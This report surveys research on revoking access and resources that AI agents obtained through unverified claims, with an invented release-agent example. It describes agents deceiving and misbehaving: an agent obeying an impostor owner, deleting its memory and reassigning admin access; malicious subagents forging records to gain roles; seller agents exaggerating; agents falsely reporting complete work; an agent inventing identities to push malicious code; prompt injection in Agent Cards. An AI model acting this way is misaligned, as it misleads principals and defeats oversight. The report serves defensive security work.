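# Withdrawing permissions and resources from AI agents that were trusted on unverified claims

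## What does it mean to take back something given to an AI agent on its word?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to act through tools, accounts or payments, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent booking a holiday, which browses for recommendations, searches for flights, and may message an airline's agent to arrange the booking. The person or organisation the agent acts for is its principal. The agent can search the web without anyone's permission, but it needs permission to read the principal's calendar or buy the ticket. Whoever gives that permission is the grantor, which can be a person, an online service or another agent. A grant can be access, a role, data, computing time or money.

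Grantors often decide whether to give an AI agent permissions or resources based on what it says about itself, such as that it works for a certain company or has finished a job. Such a statement is an unverified claim until the grantor checks it against independent evidence. If the claim proves false, the grantor will want to take back what the agent received. How much the grantor can recover depends mostly on the kind of grant and what the agent has done with it since.

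### How an agent receives permission

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an agent typically takes in instructions, fetches further material, processes it, possibly takes an action and returns a response. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared interface between models and outside software. That protocol relies on OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens, which are digital credentials that a service accepts as proof of permission. A token's scope can range from one calendar for one hour to a whole account with no end date.

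Authentication confirms who an agent is, and authorisation determines what it may do. A service can easily authorise a request without knowing who made it. Many agents carry bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them and, as NIST's *Back to the Future* points out, do not prove identity. Anyone who finds a copy of a token in a log file can use it as well as the intended agent can. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right and 45.6% ran them on shared keys.

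Agents also get permission from other agents. In delegation, one party passes some or all of its permissions to another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) says this involves establishing who acts for whom and limiting the authority each agent receives. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, contrast delegation with impersonation. Their example is a nightclub that admits each member by a secret code. A member who tells a friend the code cannot later shut the friend out without changing the code for both, and the club cannot tell which of them came in. They use the term "delegation" only when the owner can revoke the permission separately and trace its use to the person who received it. A company therefore gives up some of its power to withdraw access as soon as it lends an agent an employee's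 password.

Permissions are harder to take back when they have been passed down a chain of agents. Each agent should pass on less authority than it received, but Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets a service several steps down verify the whole chain back to a human.

### What an agent can claim, and what could check it

Claims about identity are the easiest to verify. An identity service can inspect a program that requests a credential, including its software image and cloud account, and refuse an impostor. Many agents offer much less evidence. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an agent publishes an "Agent Card" with its name, operator and skills, but Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party vouches for where the underlying model came from or how it behaves.

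An attestation, a statement signed by a third party, is better evidence, but it proves who made the statement, not that the statement is true. The web standards body W3C has a format for such statements, and most of the format's specifications had become web standards by May 2025 (*Verifiable Credentials Overview*, 2025). W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) says that the verifiability of a credential "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) makes the same point about web certificates, which authenticate a domain but give no evidence of its owner's conduct. Even a correct identity may be of little use after an agent has caused harm. Bucci and colleagues compare an agent's identifier to the chassis number of a car that has just run into yours. You need a responsible party, and a program that exists for seconds cannot be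 one.

Authority is a separate matter, because an agent can be what it claims to be and still lack its principal's consent to a particular act. South and colleagues imagine a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settling a patient's claim, while a malicious agent poses as the hospital to submit fraudulent bills. The insurer needs to know that the hospital authorized the bill. A credential signed by the hospital, naming the agent and the limits of its permission, would be good evidence, as would a phone call to the hospital on a number the agent did not supply.

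A test is the natural evidence of an agent's capability. South and colleagues describe a text-only agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with a physician's credentials. The portal treats the agent as having a physician's abilities and opens every record to it, including a video assessment that it cannot process. The agent produces a diagnosis without the video. A trial on a sample case would have exposed this limitation. Test results go out of date, though, because a new configuration can change an agent's behaviour between the test and the job. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user reports about delegation failures, 3.1% of reports concerned agents misrepresenting their tools or capabilities and 10.3% concerned agents misrepresenting what they had done. These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents make false claims.

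Researchers have compared agents' reports with the traces left by their completed work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a case in which a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added some code and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's routine discarded every block of database commands it was supposed to run. Of the 435 work reports they sampled, 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files, then checked the logs themselves. In 67.9% of runs the agent had not looked at every file, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs it either claimed a full review or did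 not mention the gap.

Asking the agent whether it has finished is no substitute for such records. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), agents that judged their own work accepted their own claims without checking them, even when they could see the specification. A second model acting as judge can also be mistaken. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that automated judges treated confident closing language as evidence of completion and, in one set of tasks, treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. Yang's and Smyth's teams had the agents' logs. A grantor dealing with another company's agent usually does not, and any logs that company provides would also need to be verified, so it is safer to inspect the finished product.

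Claims about intention are the hardest to check. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and Otsuka and colleagues explain why existing tools cannot verify it. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a document that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Secure hardware can confirm that the agent's code is unmodified, and a cryptographic proof can confirm that it has valid permission to open a database. Both checks can be correct while the agent copies the database out for the attacker. Monitoring helps somewhat, but it shows only what the agent does, not why. Claims about intention also concern future acts, which the next document the agent reads may change, while the other claims are already true or false when the grantor checks them.

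The practical response is to rely less on the agent's claim. Bucci and colleagues suggest that someone who wants an agent to check a bank balance should not give it permission to spend. Withholding that permission is an example of "constraint". *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) uses Hu and Rong's taxonomy of six bases of trust between agents, which includes both constraint and the agent's own claim.

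### Withdrawal, restoration and compensation

Withdrawal ends a grant so that nobody can use it again. Revocation is the technical act of invalidating a particular credential, and it may be only part of withdrawal. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which covers agents that act inside their users' accounts, calls for revocation to invalidate active credentials, stop automated actions already under way and trigger duties to delete data. Cancelling a token does the first of these but may not do the other two.

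Restoration returns the affected state to exactly what it was before an action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for it. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The party restoring it must already have the power to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change may meet only the first requirement.

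Compensation is a later action that makes up for an effect without erasing it. *POLAR* (2026) traces the idea to the 1987 "Saga" pattern for handling long database transactions, in which each step has a counter-step to run if a later one fails. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. The recipient now has two messages, and may have acted on the first before the second arrived.

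Doing one of these does not accomplish the others. A company can revoke an agent's token and still have the faulty software that the agent used it to install. If the company restores the software but leaves the token valid, the agent can install the faulty version again. A refund changes neither the access nor the software. Restoration can also cause new damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that a colleague had edited after the agent, the colleague's work was lost in all eight tests.

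Grants differ in what remains after withdrawal. An agent that loses plain access keeps nothing, though any changes it made persist. When an agent loses a role, such as approver of invoices, the approvals it gave remain, and perhaps also permissions it passed on. Withdrawing a role may not even end access. In VERA, a design that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes, other agents keep their access to a shared agent as long as one independent chain of permission is valid. Information stays with whoever has read it, and a duty to delete it depends on that party's cooperation. The grantor can cancel unused computing time, but *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats time already used as a sunk cost. Whether money can be recovered depends on the means of payment.

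### An invented example

In this invented case, an agent tells a company that it is a supplier's authorised release agent, the program that installs the supplier's software updates, and that it has finished migrating the company's data to a new system. Without checking either claim, the company gives the agent a deployment token that lets it change live software for the next hour, read access to customer records, 500 dollars of computing credit and a 2,000 dollar milestone payment for the migration. Twenty minutes later the real supplier calls, and the company learns that the agent has no connection with the supplier and has migrated nothing. By then the agent has installed one change, read some of the records and used 180 dollars of the credit.

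| Grant | Withdrawal | Restoration | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment token | Revoke it, or wait for it to expire | Reinstall the earlier software, if a copy exists and no outsider has acted on the change | Repairs for affected customers |
| Customer records | Close the access | None for records already read | Notices and help for the people concerned |
| 500 dollars of credit | Cancel the unspent 320 dollars | None for the 180 dollars used | A claim against whoever runs the agent |
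| 2,000 dollar payment | Stop any further payment | Depends on how the company paid | A refund or a legal claim |

The token looks like the most dangerous item and is the easiest to withdraw. The exposure window is the time during which an unjustified grant remains usable. Because the claim was false from the start, the window opened when the company issued the token. It lasts an hour if nobody revokes the token. Revoking the token after 20 minutes shortens the window to 20 minutes plus however long the services take to stop accepting it, but does not remove the change already installed.

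Closing access to the records protects only those the agent has not yet read. A backup does not help, because the company still has its own copies and restoring them would not change what the agent's operator now knows. Unless the company logged each record the agent opened, it may not learn which ones to worry about.

For the same lie, discovered at the same moment, how much the company recovers depends mostly on how it paid. The company laid out 2,500 dollars in credit and cash. If the payment cannot be reversed and the operator will not refund it, the company gets back only the 320 dollars of unspent credit, or about 13%. If the 2,000 dollars are still in escrow, an arrangement that holds money until stated conditions determine who receives it, the company gets back 2,320 dollars, or about 93%.

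The agent made several claims at once, and in a real dispute some might turn out to be false and others true. If it really had been the supplier's agent and the migration had been half done, the company would have had reason to withhold the payment but leave the token active so the agent could finish. A grantor who records which claim each grant was based on can withdraw only the grants whose claims turn out to be false.

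A company can also decide better beforehand which claims to check. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat how easily a task's outcome can be verified and how easily its effects can be reversed as separate properties. The company could have verified the migration in a few minutes by opening the new system and looking for its data, whereas it might never recover the 2,000 dollar payment. Checking the agent's identity and authority would have taken a call to the supplier. Official US guidance does not yet help much with a case like this one, because Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of their initial effort. The project is also still soliciting comments, according to its page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE).

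## How readily are AI agents given access or work on false claims?

The company in the invented example gave an unknown agent a token, customer records and money because it believed the agent's claims. AI agents make the same mistake when they are the ones granting access or resources, and researchers can measure how often by making false claims to them and recording what they hand over. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested six models in *The Show-Up Attack* and found that an unsupported claim succeeded between 1% and 83% of the time, depending on the model. When forged records accompanied the claim, it succeeded at least 53% of the time with every model.

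### A false owner

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break them. People and agents talked on Discord, a chat platform. Each agent had an owner, who had configured it and could change or revoke its permissions.

A researcher kept asking an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because the account still had the same Discord user ID, which doesn't change with the display name.

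Next the researcher opened a private channel under the same false name. There, Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own warnings about the account. It judged the researcher by display name and tone, and this time it accepted the claim. On the researcher's instructions, it prepared to shut down, and it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of the people it had dealt with. It also took on a new name and reassigned administrative access.

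The refusal did not carry over because Ash's suspicion existed only in the first conversation. Checking the user ID was a good way to verify identity, but Ash had nothing to compare it with in the new channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions, which would probably have worked here. This would help less with an agent that also takes orders by email or on other platforms, where no such ID may exist.

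Someone who falsely claims to be the owner can do more damage than most false claimants, because the owner is the person who can withdraw what the agent has given away. Once Ash had reassigned administrative access, the real Chris could no longer count on being able to do so. This is only one case, and twenty people were looking for failures, so it shows that a weakness exists but not how often it would matter.

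A model can also accept a false identity without granting the user any new permissions. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five chat models that the user was one of their developers, and all five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked the models to devise a test of the claim. Claude refused. ChatGPT asked questions but said that good answers would demonstrate knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote their own questions, graded answers that the researchers had prepared from documentation and general engineering knowledge, and accepted the user as a developer. When the researchers asked Qwen and Mistral what the new status allowed, both answered that it changed nothing.

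This was a small, staged study in which the models had no tools, and a model's statement that it would grant nothing new is weaker evidence than an actual refusal. The study still helps explain what went wrong with Ash, which could act on its own judgment of who was speaking and deleted files when that judgment was wrong. Ash's mistake would have mattered much less if a separate identity service had controlled permissions.

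### A subagent that asks for a larger role

In the system that Zhang and colleagues built, a supervisor agent receives the user's request, chooses which of nine subagents will work on it, and decides what each one does and what information it receives. The subagents handle services such as messages, payments and web browsing, and each has a fixed set of tools.

The researchers imagined a phone whose main assistant coordinates agents from many apps. An app's maker might want its agent involved in more of the user's tasks, to collect data or get attention. In the experiments, a malicious subagent tries to get the supervisor to involve it in tasks outside its scope. For instance, a request to send Bob a good-morning message needs only the messaging agent. The attack succeeds if the supervisor asks the payment agent who should send the message, or gives it the task to pass on. The payment agent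 gets no new tools, but it does get a role in the task and any information that comes with it.

Zhang's team assembled 188 tasks, most of them adapted from two existing benchmarks. They first ran each task without an attack, then reviewed the record by hand to determine which subagents the task needed. In the main experiment, the malicious subagent had one opportunity to attack, during a task that properly belonged to it. The supervisor then handled two to four ordinary tasks without further interference.

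In the first version, the subagent claimed without evidence that its role had expanded. In the second, it fabricated records of similar tasks that had gone through it before. In the third, it misled other subagents into recommending it. The table shows the fraction of later out-of-scope tasks in which the malicious subagent took part.

| Model | Bare claim | Forged records | Misled agents' recommendation |
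|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

Gemini-3.6-Flash's result is the most worrying. It accepted forged records almost every time but was fairly hard to fool with bare claims, so a developer who tested only bare claims would miss the problem. The records should not have made the claim more credible, because they came from the same subagent and nobody had checked them either. Unlike the other models, GLM-5.3 accepted the bare claim more often than the forgery. GPT-5.6-Sol usually accepted the claim without forged records.

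The same model played every agent in these runs, so a high success rate could reflect the attacker's skill as well as the supervisor's gullibility. The researchers therefore also ran Qwen3.8-Flash as the attacker against all six supervisors. Using only its own messages, it succeeded in between 32% of tasks (against DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and 73% (against GPT-5.6-Sol), so general capability evidently does not protect a model from these attacks.

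Pressure worked less well than recommendation with all six models. When colluding subagents refused to cooperate unless the supervisor went through the malicious one, the success rate with Kimi-K3 was 9%, compared with 70% for a recommendation.

A user would have had little reason to suspect anything, because under the bare claim five of the six supervisors still completed every task and the sixth, GPT-5.6-Sol, completed 96%. Zhang's team found a possible warning sign in the logs. When the attack succeeded, tasks used an average of 4.43 more tool calls than the same tasks without an attack, compared with 0.58 more when it failed. The team has not yet established how reliably this would catch an attacker.

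### Claims that stay in memory

A supervisor that rejects a claim once may accept it later. When Zhang and colleagues reran bare-claim attacks from the same starting point, the chance of at least one success with Qwen3.8-Flash or Gemini-3.6-Flash rose from under 20% to around 65%. In another experiment, the supervisor remembered earlier claims, and a growing number of ordinary tasks separated each claim from the next. The figure for Gemini-3.6-Flash reached 100% after three exposures, and the figure for Kimi-K3 rose from about 20% after one exposure to nearly 90% after nine.

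The researchers followed one run with Qwen3.8-Flash for 100 tasks. The malicious subagent made its claim nine times, the last at task 63. Its success rate was close to zero at first and rose to 20% to 30% by the later claims. The rate kept rising after the claims stopped and peaked at about 67% near task 80. It then declined as ordinary tasks filled the memory, but it did not return to zero.

The researchers calculated that rate over the 15 most recent ordinary tasks, so by task 80 it covered only work done after the last false claim, when the supervisor was acting on what it had stored. This is one run of one model, and the effect might fade faster or slower in other runs. But it shows why withdrawal can be difficult, since a role that exists only in a supervisor's memory has no credential to revoke. Someone has to find and remove the stored claim. If the operator only disconnects the subagent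 for a while, the supervisor could start using it again as soon as it returns.

Memory can also lose the fact that a claim was doubtful. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that even without an attacker, ordinary summaries and memory notes often keep the claim that an action was authorised but drop the warning that nobody has verified it. Without the warning, one small model's approval of risky requests rose from 5% to 60%. Ash's private channel had a similar effect, because the request arrived there without the earlier suspicion.

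A stored claim can change after the agent has accepted it. In another case that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher who was not the owner persuaded Ash to keep a link to a shared set of rules that the researcher could still edit. Later edits led Ash to remove people from the Discord server. Checking the rules when Ash adopted them would not have prevented this.

The defences that Zhang's team tried were only partly effective. Instructing the supervisor not to accept claims of authority from other agents cut the bare claim's success rate with GPT-5.6-Sol from 83% to 26%. The instruction had little effect when the malicious subagent pretended that a new request was part of a task it was already doing. With GPT-5.6-Sol, it increased the attack's success when the supporting evidence was a web page that the attacker controlled.

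They also required all assignments to go through the supervisor, so subagents could not pass work to each other. This reduced some attacks, but misled recommendations still worked more than 85% of the time with both models they tested. The attacker still influenced who got the task but no longer took it over, which is a real improvement if the main worry is the information that comes with a task. Longer reasoning did not consistently help, and one kind of attack on Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded more often as the model reasoned more.

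### Sellers that want to be chosen

An agent can also win work by advertising, without lying about who it is. Many agents choose tools from public lists in which each provider writes its own description. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two tools that were identical except that one had an edited description. A combination of edits made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original. Mentioning a well-known company or person raised GPT-4.1's use of a tool by up to 44%, but barely affected Qwen2.5-7B's. Because both tools worked equally well, the experiment didn't measure the harm done when a description leads a model to choose a worse tool.

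*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested how praise and checkable facts in a tool's description affect whether two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, choose the tool. Some descriptions included praise with no checkable content, such as "world-class", while others included a specification, such as the grid resolution of a weather forecast. Four kinds of praise together raised the share of trials in which the model chose the tool by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A specification raised it by 28 points for nano and by about as much as the praise for mini.

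Praise never drew either model to a tool that covered the wrong region or language, but it raised nano's choice of tools whose numerical limits were too small for the job from 16% to 51%. The worst case involved a 300 MB file, with one tool limited to 5 MB and the other to 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool in half the trials without praise and in 80% with it. Putting the limits in separate fields and leaving out the sales text raised nano's correct choices on numerical limits from 49% to 88%.

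Wang tested two small models choosing between two tools, separated numerical limits from other limits after seeing the data, and still awaits independent ratings of the praise phrases, so the numbers may change. Even so, a grantor who can take work back only when a claim proves false would have no grounds to do so here, because every inadequate tool in the test stated its limit truthfully and nobody can later prove that "world-class" was false.

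Real sellers can repeatedly rewrite their descriptions in response to one another. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a market in which AI agents did this. They took ten data-collecting tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from a public store, ran each on thirty products or accounts, and recorded which of twelve kinds of information it returned, such as price or bestseller rank. This gave them 360 questions per platform and showed which tools could answer each one. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the questions, and four of the ten could answer none.

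Each tool had a seller agent, which saw the vendor's original description, a real sample of the tool's output, every rival's current description and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only instruction was to get its tool selected more often, with nothing about honesty or exaggeration. The sellers had nineteen chances to rewrite their descriptions. After each one, buyer agents chose a tool for every question using only the descriptions.

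The researchers compared each claim with both the sample output the seller had seen and what the tool returned when they ran it. A seller might reasonably claim that its tool returns customer ratings if its sample included one, even if the tool fails on most other products, but not if the sample had no rating.

By the end, the average Amazon description from sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash contained 4.7 claims that the sample contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 under any other model. The sellers also copied whichever descriptions were attracting the most buyers, and in one round six tools opened with the same sentence. Buyers in these markets could no longer tell the tools apart and took the first one on the list 61% to 79% of the time, even though the researchers shuffled the list for every question. On Amazon, the buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28%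 expected from choosing at random. On Instagram, it fell from 77% to 40%.

Sellers on the other four models also exaggerated, but buyers were largely unharmed. Descriptions remained different enough to compare, and most of the added claims matched the sample output, so longer feature lists often helped buyers find suitable tools. Buyers therefore kept choosing tools that could do the work, and the tools that could answer almost nothing won at most 18 of the 7,200 choices in any of these markets. Buyers' success never ended more than seven points below its starting level, and it ended higher in eleven of the sixteen markets.

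Good sellers often lost business even when buyers did no worse. When sellers ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the most capable Amazon tool's share of choices fell from about 63% to 21%. The buyers went to other competent tools, so a platform that monitored only buyers' success would have missed the seller's loss.

The instructions and incentives were the same in every market, so the difference between the markets came from the seller models. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. If every seller wants to be chosen regardless of what its tool can do, theory predicts that all of them will make whatever claims attract buyers, until the claims carry no information. Four of the five models stopped well short of that, though nothing in the market forced them to. When Tang and colleagues added one sentence asking sellers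 to claim only what their tools return, exaggeration under Gemini 3.8 Flash became mild. Buyers cannot rely on that sentence being included, because the vendor writes the seller's instructions.

The market was also harder for buyers than many real ones. Buyers could not see vendors' names, prices or usage counts, and they started each question with no memory of earlier ones, so they could not learn to avoid a tool that had failed them. A platform that monitors tools as they run could publish what they actually return, and an agent registry could similarly publish reputation scores.

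### Deception, exaggeration and error

Researchers designed the malicious subagents in the Show-Up experiments to deceive. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to win approval from an overseeing agent and found that deception raised approval by about 31 percentage points, more than argument or threats did. Agents can also deceive without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which an agent invented online identities and used them to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive, but the testers had given it open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the incident does not indicate how likely such deception is in ordinary use.

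The Toolflation sellers had an incentive to exaggerate, though they weren't instructed to. Agents that misreport their own work often have no incentive that a user could see. Researchers can't observe an agent's intention directly, so it is more practical to check whether the agent already had evidence that contradicted its claim. Smyth and colleagues did this for the file reviews described earlier, using the agent's own log. About two thirds of the reports that hid skipped files explicitly claimed a complete review, and the rest didn't mention the skipped files. The prompts were neutral, and the files were short enough for the models to read in full.

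These false claims were probably not all honest errors, since the log was available to the agent. Some may come from training that rewards work for looking finished. The claims concealed real failures. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

Other false reports look more like ordinary mistakes, such as when an agent misreads an error message or blames the wrong piece of code. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 unfaithful claims by coding agents into misreported observations, misattributed evidence, overstated success and faulty technical explanations. Shapira and colleagues also saw agents report that they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible.

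An honest mistake can do as much damage as a lie once other agents rely on it. For example, an agent told that a protection is in place may leave out its own. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) describes a working system in which agents announced their fixes to one another. A re-check found that 40% of the fixes to code did not hold up, but the whole sample had only ten claims, so this figure illustrates the problem and is not a usable rate.

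The distinction matters most once the grantor discovers the falsehood. If an agent honestly misread a test result, the grantor can have the work redone and may reasonably leave the agent's access alone. But if the agent invented an identity, everything else the grantor accepted on its word is also in doubt. Exaggeration is harder to judge, because a seller that overstates its tool's features might still have the best tool on the list.

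### From the laboratory to deployment

Most of these experiments measure how often a false claim works once someone has made it, but not how often anyone makes one. The proportion of agents that wrongly gain a role depends on both. As a hypothetical example, if one subagent in a thousand lied about its role and the supervisor believed 83% of such lies, fewer than one subagent in a thousand would wrongly gain a role.

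That calculation assumes that liars arrive at random and try only once. A determined attacker can look for the most credulous supervisor and try again after a refusal, and the results on repeated attempts suggest that retrying would help. Attackers may also find better approaches than the six that Zhang and colleagues tried. However, a deployed system might fix in advance which agent handles which task, or require a person to approve any change of role. The main Show-Up experiment included neither safeguard, and a system with both could give little to liars even if its supervisor were gullible.

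Results from one model or prompt may not carry over to another. Adding one sentence changed the Toolflation sellers' behaviour and GPT-5.6-Sol's response to a bare claim. Real systems also mix models from different companies, whereas Zhang's supervisor and its honest subagents always ran on the same model.

Evidence from ordinary use is scarcer. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour the researchers identified. The study is closer to deployment than the experiments are, but the percentage is a share of those episodes, not of all sessions, so it doesn't give the chance that a particular report is false.

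## What evidence should keep a grant in force or end it?

A grantor that records which claim each grant depends on can withdraw the right grants when a claim proves false. It can also recheck the claims while the agent is working, before the agent has used everything it received.

### Grants that depend on recorded claims

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a system that keeps such a record and acts on it. The grantor sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. Within that ceiling, the agent's current permissions depend on claims about it, and each claim depends on evidence such as a test result. When something changes, the system follows these links to find the claims the change could affect, and it leaves alone the permissions that don't depend on them.

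Evidence supports a claim only if it is still valid and applies to present conditions. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent tested under certain assumptions about market volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption means that the test no longer covers the situation, but it doesn't make the test result false or show that the agent is unsafe. The system can then lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval, or restrict the agent to making recommendations. It can restore the permissions when new evidence supports them.

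Shajari built a prototype and ran it on simulated trading scenarios, in which permissions shrank and recovered as the rules required. This shows that software can apply such rules, but not that grantors would record the right assumptions, and an unrecorded assumption cannot trigger a review.

For the release agent, the record might look like this:

| Grant | Claim it rests on | Independent evidence | When to review it |
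|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment token | The agent acts for the supplier | The supplier's confirmation of this agent and this release | The release is live, or the supplier denies or stops confirming the claim |
| Customer records | The agent acts for the supplier and needs these records | The same confirmation, and a contract that names the data | The migration ends, or the agent opens unrelated records |
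| Computing credit | The agent still has work to do for the supplier | The contract and a list of remaining work | The work ends, or spending does not match it |
| Milestone payment | The migration is complete | The company's data in the new system | Before the company pays |

A claim can expire, be contradicted by evidence or become impossible to check, and the company should respond differently in each case. Suppose the supplier had confirmed the agent for one release. The company should end the token once that release is live, even though nobody has done anything wrong. If the supplier says it has never heard of the agent, the company should stop every grant that relied on the agent's identity. If the supplier doesn't answer, the company has learned nothing about the agent, but it also can't justify letting an agent it can't verify change live software, so it should suspend the token until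 someone answers. It could reasonably leave access to public documentation open, because the agent can do little harm with it.

### Events that should prompt a review

The simplest reason to end a grant is that the task is over, because the agent no longer needs the access even if all its claims were true. The grantor may have trouble knowing when a task is over, since agents often misreport their own work. Although it would be a mistake to pay for the work on the agent's word, the grantor can safely end access on it, because if the report is false, the agent only has to ask again.

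A task can also enter a phase that the grantor did not have in mind. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, describe a coding agent that moves from testing its changes locally to publishing them. The agent and its tools have not changed, so a monitor that checks only for changes in the agent would not detect that its actions have become more consequential. In another example, from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one. Both hold valid credentials, so a monitor that checks one credential at a time would not detect that together they can buy two items.

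A change of software matters because the grantor's evidence concerned the earlier version. Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that can make a grant out of date:

- the agent's model, instructions or memory
- its tools
- the agents it delegates to
- the phase of the task
- outside material that starts to guide its behaviour
- the safeguards around it

A grantor could tie the grant to a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's whole state. That would catch every change but also end grants over many harmless ones. Tying the grant to the agent's list of tools would cause fewer interruptions but miss more changes. For instance, a tool may begin forwarding data to an outside company while its name and inputs stay the same.

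Zhang and Zhang propose that the grantor state in advance which kinds of change leave a grant in force. Any other change would suspend the grant before the agent's next protected action, however small that action is. They also prove that changes in the agent cannot take it past the ceiling if delegated permissions stay within the ceiling and a monitor beyond the agent's control checks every protected action and correctly bounds what each one can do. They have not measured how often their scheme would suspend honest agents' grants.

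A new owner can take over an agent without changing any of its software. ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for registering agents, makes each agent's identity an asset that its owner can transfer. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the registry clears the agent's payment address when the identity is transferred. The ratings stay with the identity, so the new owner also acquires the old owner's reputation. A grantor that relied on the old owner's promises should ask the new owner to make them again. A transfer is not suspicious in itself. For example, one platform's account passed on 6,909 of the 6,975 identities it had received, apparently because it was used to distribute them.

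If the release agent starts exporting customer records, the company should stop it because that is outside its declared purpose. The company still wouldn't know whether the agent had lied about whom it worked for, because a genuine release agent might do the same after reading a document with hidden instructions. Good behaviour doesn't confirm an agent's claims either. In the Show-Up experiments, supervisors completed nearly all of their users' tasks while a malicious subagent took part in many of them.

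When a credential's issuer withdraws its support, the grantor needs to know why. The issuer may have discovered a fraud, or the agent's owner may have lost a signing key or stopped paying a subscription. Until the grantor finds out, it should treat the claim as unsupported rather than false. An issuer's continued support is also weak evidence, because the issuer may not have noticed a problem. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) describes a chain in which agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C. If an attacker takes over A, the credentials of B and C remain valid, even though C may now be doing the attacker's work.

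Some evidence comes from the agent itself, such as a log of successful tests. An agent that can produce its own good record and benefit from it has some control over its own permissions. Zhang and Zhang would let a good record increase the share of the ceiling that an agent can use, but only a new decision by the user can raise the ceiling itself.

### What a signed Agent Card proves

A signature on an Agent Card, which is optional under the Agent2Agent protocol, shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it since. Like any attestation, it does not show that the content is true. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that a validly signed card can still contain false claims or hidden instructions, but it does not measure how many signed cards are deceptive.

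They looked for cards at 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid ones. Two people independently read and labelled every card, then settled their ten disagreements by discussion. They judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein, and its marketing text included an instruction that Einstein "should be the top recommendation". A signature on that card would have confirmed only who wrote the instruction.

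Signatures help more against an intruder who takes over an honest provider's website and replaces its card. Without the provider's signing key, the intruder can't sign the replacement. But this protects only grantors who require a signature and already know which key to expect.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a checker called SECCARD to catch deceptive text. It combines fixed rules with a language model that judges the card's meaning. To test it, they took 60 benign cards from the internet and altered each in ten ways, for example by adding a misleading skill. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, SECCARD caught 97.0% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals.

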